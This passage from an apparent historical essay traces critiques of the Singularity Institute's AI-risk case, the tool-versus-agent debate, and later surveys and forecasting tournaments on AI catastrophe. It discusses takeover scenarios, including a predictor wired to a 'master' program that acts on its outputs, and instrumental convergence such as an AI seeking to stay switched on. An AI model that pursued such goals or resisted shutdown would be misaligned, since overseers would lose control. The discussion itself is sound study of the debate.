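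Goertzel based the rest of his assessment on his own experience. He had known only one Extropian well, the computer scientist Sasha Chislenko, who had died that year. He guessed that Extropian beliefs had comforted Chislenko and might comfort others, though he warned against generalising from one person. Four or five years earlier, he had posted a question to the Extropians list, suggesting that all cultures shared compassion as a moral value. He hoped for a deep discussion but got some insults and some rebuttals in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand, and then the members returned to their earlier topics. He left the list without paying the annual fee it charged after 30 free days.

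The fee may have mattered more than the insults. People who enjoyed the list would pay it, but those whose first question went badly probably wouldn't, so the list could lose its dissenters without banning anyone. But one thread isn't enough to tell how members usually treated dissent, and some members did answer Goertzel with arguments.

Goertzel was also explaining a belief by what it did for the believer, much as members of these forums explained their critics' beliefs, but a comforting belief can still be true. His better objection was that Extropians paid little attention to how the wealth from new technology would reach the poor. He can't have thought them closed to argument, since he was posting on SL4 within weeks of writing the essay.

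Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who taught at the San Francisco Art Institute, was much harsher. On his blog he called Yudkowsky a "Robot Cultist" and mocked the movement for expecting a godlike Friendly AI to give its members eternal life. In January 2016 he examined a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky described meeting executives and investors at a private conference. Yudkowsky had written that they were visibly smarter than average people and seemed "happier and more alive". (The reader who drew Carrico's attention to it was Jim Fehlinger, whom Yudkowsky had answered with ten links in 2001.)

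Carrico reprinted long passages from Yudkowsky with his own comments in between. He pointed out that readers had only Yudkowsky's word for how intelligent the conversation was. He added that people might talk fast because they are used to selling things, and might accept each other's suggestions because they want to make contacts. These are good objections, and Yudkowsky had called the sample cherry-picked. Carrico's readers could check from the passages whether Yudkowsky ranked people as Carrico said, but not whether Carrico's many remarks about Yudkowsky's insecurity and immaturity were true.

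The charge of "cult" is more useful when broken into questions people can answer, such as whether members could criticise the leader and stay. On SL4, Bill Hibbard criticised Yudkowsky for three years and stayed, but Yudkowsky banned Richard Loosemore. Even a clear answer wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous, because a cult can be right about the facts. Carrico dismissed that question too, writing in the same month that AI had never arrived despite generations of confident predictions. This was fair as history but a poor guide to the next ten years.

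### Asking for the argument

By 2010 Goertzel had a different complaint, which was that he couldn't find the institute's central argument written down. His essay on its "Scary Idea", carried by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, disputed the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he promised to revise the essay if anyone sent him a clear argument. Meanwhile he put one together himself from four claims:

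- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon stop respecting ours.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff will probably produce an AI that doesn't respect our right to exist, unless its design was provably Friendly from the start.

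Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and the others less persuasive. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed a great deal over time. He expected a gradual path to AI as capable as a very intelligent human, and thought a hard takeoff very unlikely before then. He doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, because the proof would depend on current physics and on an exact definition of safety that nobody had. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics by experiment.

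"Very probably" is a high standard for an argument with four parts, because the doubts about each part add up. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, someone would need to be more than 97% sure of each claim, given the ones before it. But Goertzel's claims overlap, and the institute might have chosen different ones, so readers needed the institute's own version of the argument to do this calculation properly.

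A LessWrong reader later answered that the argument was simple and direct, and set it out in four steps. He thought nobody who accepted a hard takeoff could refute it. Another reader replied that two of the steps had no impressive technical support, and that many people expect an intelligent mind to recognise moral law. Yudkowsky had held that belief in 1996.

Goertzel had an obvious interest in the answer because he was building an AI. He was also still one of the institute's advisers. If he couldn't find a clear argument, most readers probably couldn't either, though this doesn't show that nobody had one. He wrote the essay in response to many comments on his project. One commenter, probably not connected with the institute, had told him that going ahead without being certain of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

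Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member with little formal education, made a similar request in 2010. He was deciding whether to donate to the institute and wanted independent evidence for its claims. He asked for a summary like those available on climate change, and for the opinions of informed people such as the writer Charlie Stross, who didn't seem alarmed.

One member replied that Yudkowsky was among the smartest people on the planet and had worked on the subject for about 14 years, so his beliefs were bound to be at a "very great inferential distance" from Kruel's. The member added that Kruel lacked the education to evaluate them. Kruel asked how the member could judge Yudkowsky's intelligence without being as smart himself. It was a good question, because by the member's own standard hardly anyone could check that judgement. The member was also using inferential distance to tell a listener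 to expect less explanation, although Yudkowsky had written about the idea to get speakers to explain more.

Another member answered Kruel's request by reporting Robin Hanson's estimates. Hanson put the chance that a very small group's AI would suddenly take over the world at about 1%, and the total existential risk from AI at between 1% and 50%. Kruel thanked the member and said this was the kind of informed outside opinion he had been missing. Somebody else forwarded Kruel's post to the researcher Gary Drescher for his opinion. A fourth member accused Kruel of trying to recruit a "Legion of Doom" against the institute.

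### A donor's questions

Karnofsky also had a practical interest, because people kept asking GiveWell, his charity evaluator, whether to support the institute. He wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject (GiveWell, 2010). He still didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

In May 2011, Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute, discussed its work by phone and then by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky thought it was more like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded Anthropic, said there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that trying to defuse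 it would set it off.

Karnofsky then asked why a powerful AI would have to act at all. Once people knew how to make computers do arithmetic, he wrote, the machines far surpassed us at it almost overnight without rewriting their own code. Somebody might likewise find a good method of prediction and write a program that only printed its predictions. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered" and offered three possibilities the next day. The program might be too weak to improve itself, so there would be no takeoff. It might improve itself, which was the familiar hard takeoff. Or it might be able to improve itself but be held back by protective mechanisms.

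Karnofsky asked why a program that only printed predictions would need protective mechanisms. Tallinn agreed that his own wording was wrong and changed it, but his main worry remained that somebody could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for what to do next and then did it. In his example, the master program would query the predictor for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

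Neither man attributed the other's view to personal limitations, and Tallinn corrected his answer within two days of a criticism. Karnofsky, in his reply, compared the predictor to Google Maps, which doesn't drive your car unless you connect it as a "master", a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Later events weakened this argument. Language models at first printed text for people to read, but companies soon connected them to software that lets them act.

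### The 2012 review

Karnofsky published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong in May 2012. In it, he made three objections to the institute's argument. One was that even an AI designed to be Friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof of its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them. He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers keep finding mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

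His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but a tool only displays that action, while an agent carries it out. He thought most software worked as a tool, so AI probably would too. His third objection was that the institute's scenario required many specific things to happen. He was more than 90% confident that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming irrelevant or meaningless. That prediction looks wrong now that alignment is a research field.

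The review also described claims of superior insight more directly than any other outside assessment. Karnofsky wrote that the institute and its supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He wrote that when others rejected its arguments, the institute often seemed to conclude that those people "have inferior general rationality" instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments. He expected such a group to hire people who shared its assumptions, listen mainly to them and trust its untested theories too much.

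Supporters had treated his objections as a layman's misunderstandings, and for a long time he thought they might be right. He did not argue his case until he had read most of what the institute had published and talked with both supporters and well-informed skeptics. Few critics would go to that much trouble, so the institute had probably discouraged others who never came back.

Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts on reasoning, and disagreed with little in them. But he noted that enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player don't show that the author can play. He wanted evidence such as successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars does more to make someone successful. Karnofsky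 thought rationality predicted success strongly among people as privileged as the institute's supporters. Success is a crude test, but it was fair to ask for some evidence because the institute was about to launch a group to train people in rationality.

He also asked why a theft of $118,803, over a fifth of the institute's 2009 budget, had been possible. To avoid reading every comment, he promised to consider up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute officially endorsed, which gave the institute a reason to choose its best arguments.

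Goertzel, Kruel and Karnofsky all asked for a clearer argument, but their assessments were not fully independent. Kruel had quoted Goertzel with approval and had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's review.

### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser had also read the draft, and he told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. In the comments, he listed changes since September 2011, including a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a list of research problems and several people checking the bank accounts. He added that these brought the institute only to a basic level of organisation.

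When Muehlhauser phoned the institute's advisers after becoming director, most were pleased, and he reported the typical response as "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!" He also admitted that many of the institute's improvements came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. A colleague thought the improvements had required more money, but Muehlhauser answered that the real obstacle had often been "a gap in general rationality". He wrote that the institute's staff, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were, though he still thought them more rational than most people.

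The changes began eight months before the review appeared, so it can't have caused most of them. Earlier criticism may have contributed to them. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a conversation between GiveWell and the institute in February 2011. In an interview that year, Karnofsky had already pointed out that the institute lacked endorsements and had not set tests for itself.

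The institute conceded much less on tool AI. Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that many people had a solution they thought obvious, that these solutions were all different, and that the institute couldn't have answered every one in advance. Kurzweil, for example, wanted to merge people with machines, and hardly any leading researcher had proposed tools. Yudkowsky also argued that a tool able to plan for the whole world would need much the same safety expertise as an agent. Muehlhauser added that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent because agents are more powerful. These replies addressed the objection without relying on anyone's lack of rationality.

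### Why the experts were silent

By 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate of work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that the most important question for him had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. In 2012 he had guessed that the experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to share them. He had thought the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them.

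Karnofsky gave the details in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the institute's but stated more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky heard that many of the book's points were new to people in the field. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist.

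Karnofsky had treated experts' silence as much stronger evidence that they had a counterargument than it was. For illustration, suppose experts would stay silent 90% of the time if they had a strong counterargument, and 80% of the time if they had never thought about the question. Someone who starts out undecided between these explanations should end up only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, confident that the experts have a counterargument.

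The institute's supporters were partly right that critics lacked background, since many AI researchers had never considered the argument. But telling researchers this did little to persuade them, while a clear book did much more. This fits both Yudkowsky's own advice on inferential distance and Karnofsky's complaint about the institute's writing.

Karnofsky also changed his mind about tools for technical reasons. He had expected that people would be able to see how an AI reached its answers, and that tools would be easier to build than agents. But deep learning systems were hard to interpret, and in reinforcement learning it seemed easier to build a good agent than a good tool.

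Social ties may have played a part too. According to Open Philanthropy's document, he came to think better of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do as much good as possible, and so gave more weight to arguments associated with it. By 2016 he considered the movement his organisation's closest equivalent to a peer group. His account includes failed predictions, such as his guess about how researchers would receive Bostrom's book, which makes it more convincing than the skeptical view that he had simply joined the insiders. He also said he wasn't certain that he had been right to change his mind. He credited the movement with noticing an important problem early, but still thought that much of it cared too little about testing its ideas.

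### A field with jobs and prizes

Later researchers studied a much larger community. By the 2020s, AI safety had paid jobs, conferences and grants, many of the grants from Karnofsky's organisation. The researchers' findings can suggest what to look for in the old archives, but they can't show how a few hundred hobbyists treated each other in 2001.

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of the field's "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a community decides what it knows. They examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography that found close networks and shared jargon helped a fairly small group gain a large influence on policy. The study also found that members relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked a monoculture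 in which everyone makes the same assumptions.

When the same circle of people produces forum discussions, forecasts and a prize-winning essay about a danger, an official may take these as three independent signs that the danger is serious. The early mailing lists had a simpler version of this problem, because Yudkowsky often supplied the idea, the vocabulary and the forum.

Fieldwork of this kind is good at showing how ideas and reputations spread, but it can't easily show whether the ideas are wrong. Judging the culture itself would require comparing how often different fields find and correct their mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes formal rules as a remedy, including public sharing of research materials so that outsiders can challenge the results. Its authors were promoting a code of norms, which gave them a reason to stress what was missing, but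 outsiders would find the shared materials useful even if the monoculture turned out to be mild.

### Do the unworried know less?

A survey can test the old complaint that critics hadn't done the reading. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025 and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least 57% agreed without knowing the term, which suggests that people don't need the vocabulary to be worried.

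The link between vocabulary and worry could arise because knowledge persuades people, or because people who are already persuaded go on to learn the words. Take 200 imaginary experts:

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Know the term | 30 | 10 |
| Don't know it | 40 | 120 |

Suppose a quarter of the 200 people are worried at first, and 40 of the 200, chosen at random, take a course that teaches the term. If the course raises the share of them who are worried from 25% to 75%, the result is this table. The table would be the same if 70 of the 200 were worried all along and nobody ever changed their mind, but worried people read more about the subject. In that case, 30 of the 70 might come across the term, compared with 10 of the other 130. To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after they learned the term, and ideally choose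 at random who learned it.

Field also found that the experts fell into two broad groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Someone in the first group has little reason to read about what goals AI agents would pursue, so their ignorance of the subject may result from their opinion. But people can also hold this opinion while knowing the arguments. In 2012 Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and he still saw AI as a tool.

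The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters discussed the risks of AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion and incentives to persuade one another did little to close the gap.

The institute then brought together 22 people for a longer exchange. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters. They read each other's arguments and looked together for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither side moved much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow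 the gap by only about one percentage point.

The gap between the skeptics and the worried group is hard to attribute to skeptics not having heard the argument. This doesn't show that the skeptics were right, and superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts have. When the same people considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human wellbeing, the skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The skeptics thought AI could go badly wrong, but expected it to take much longer.
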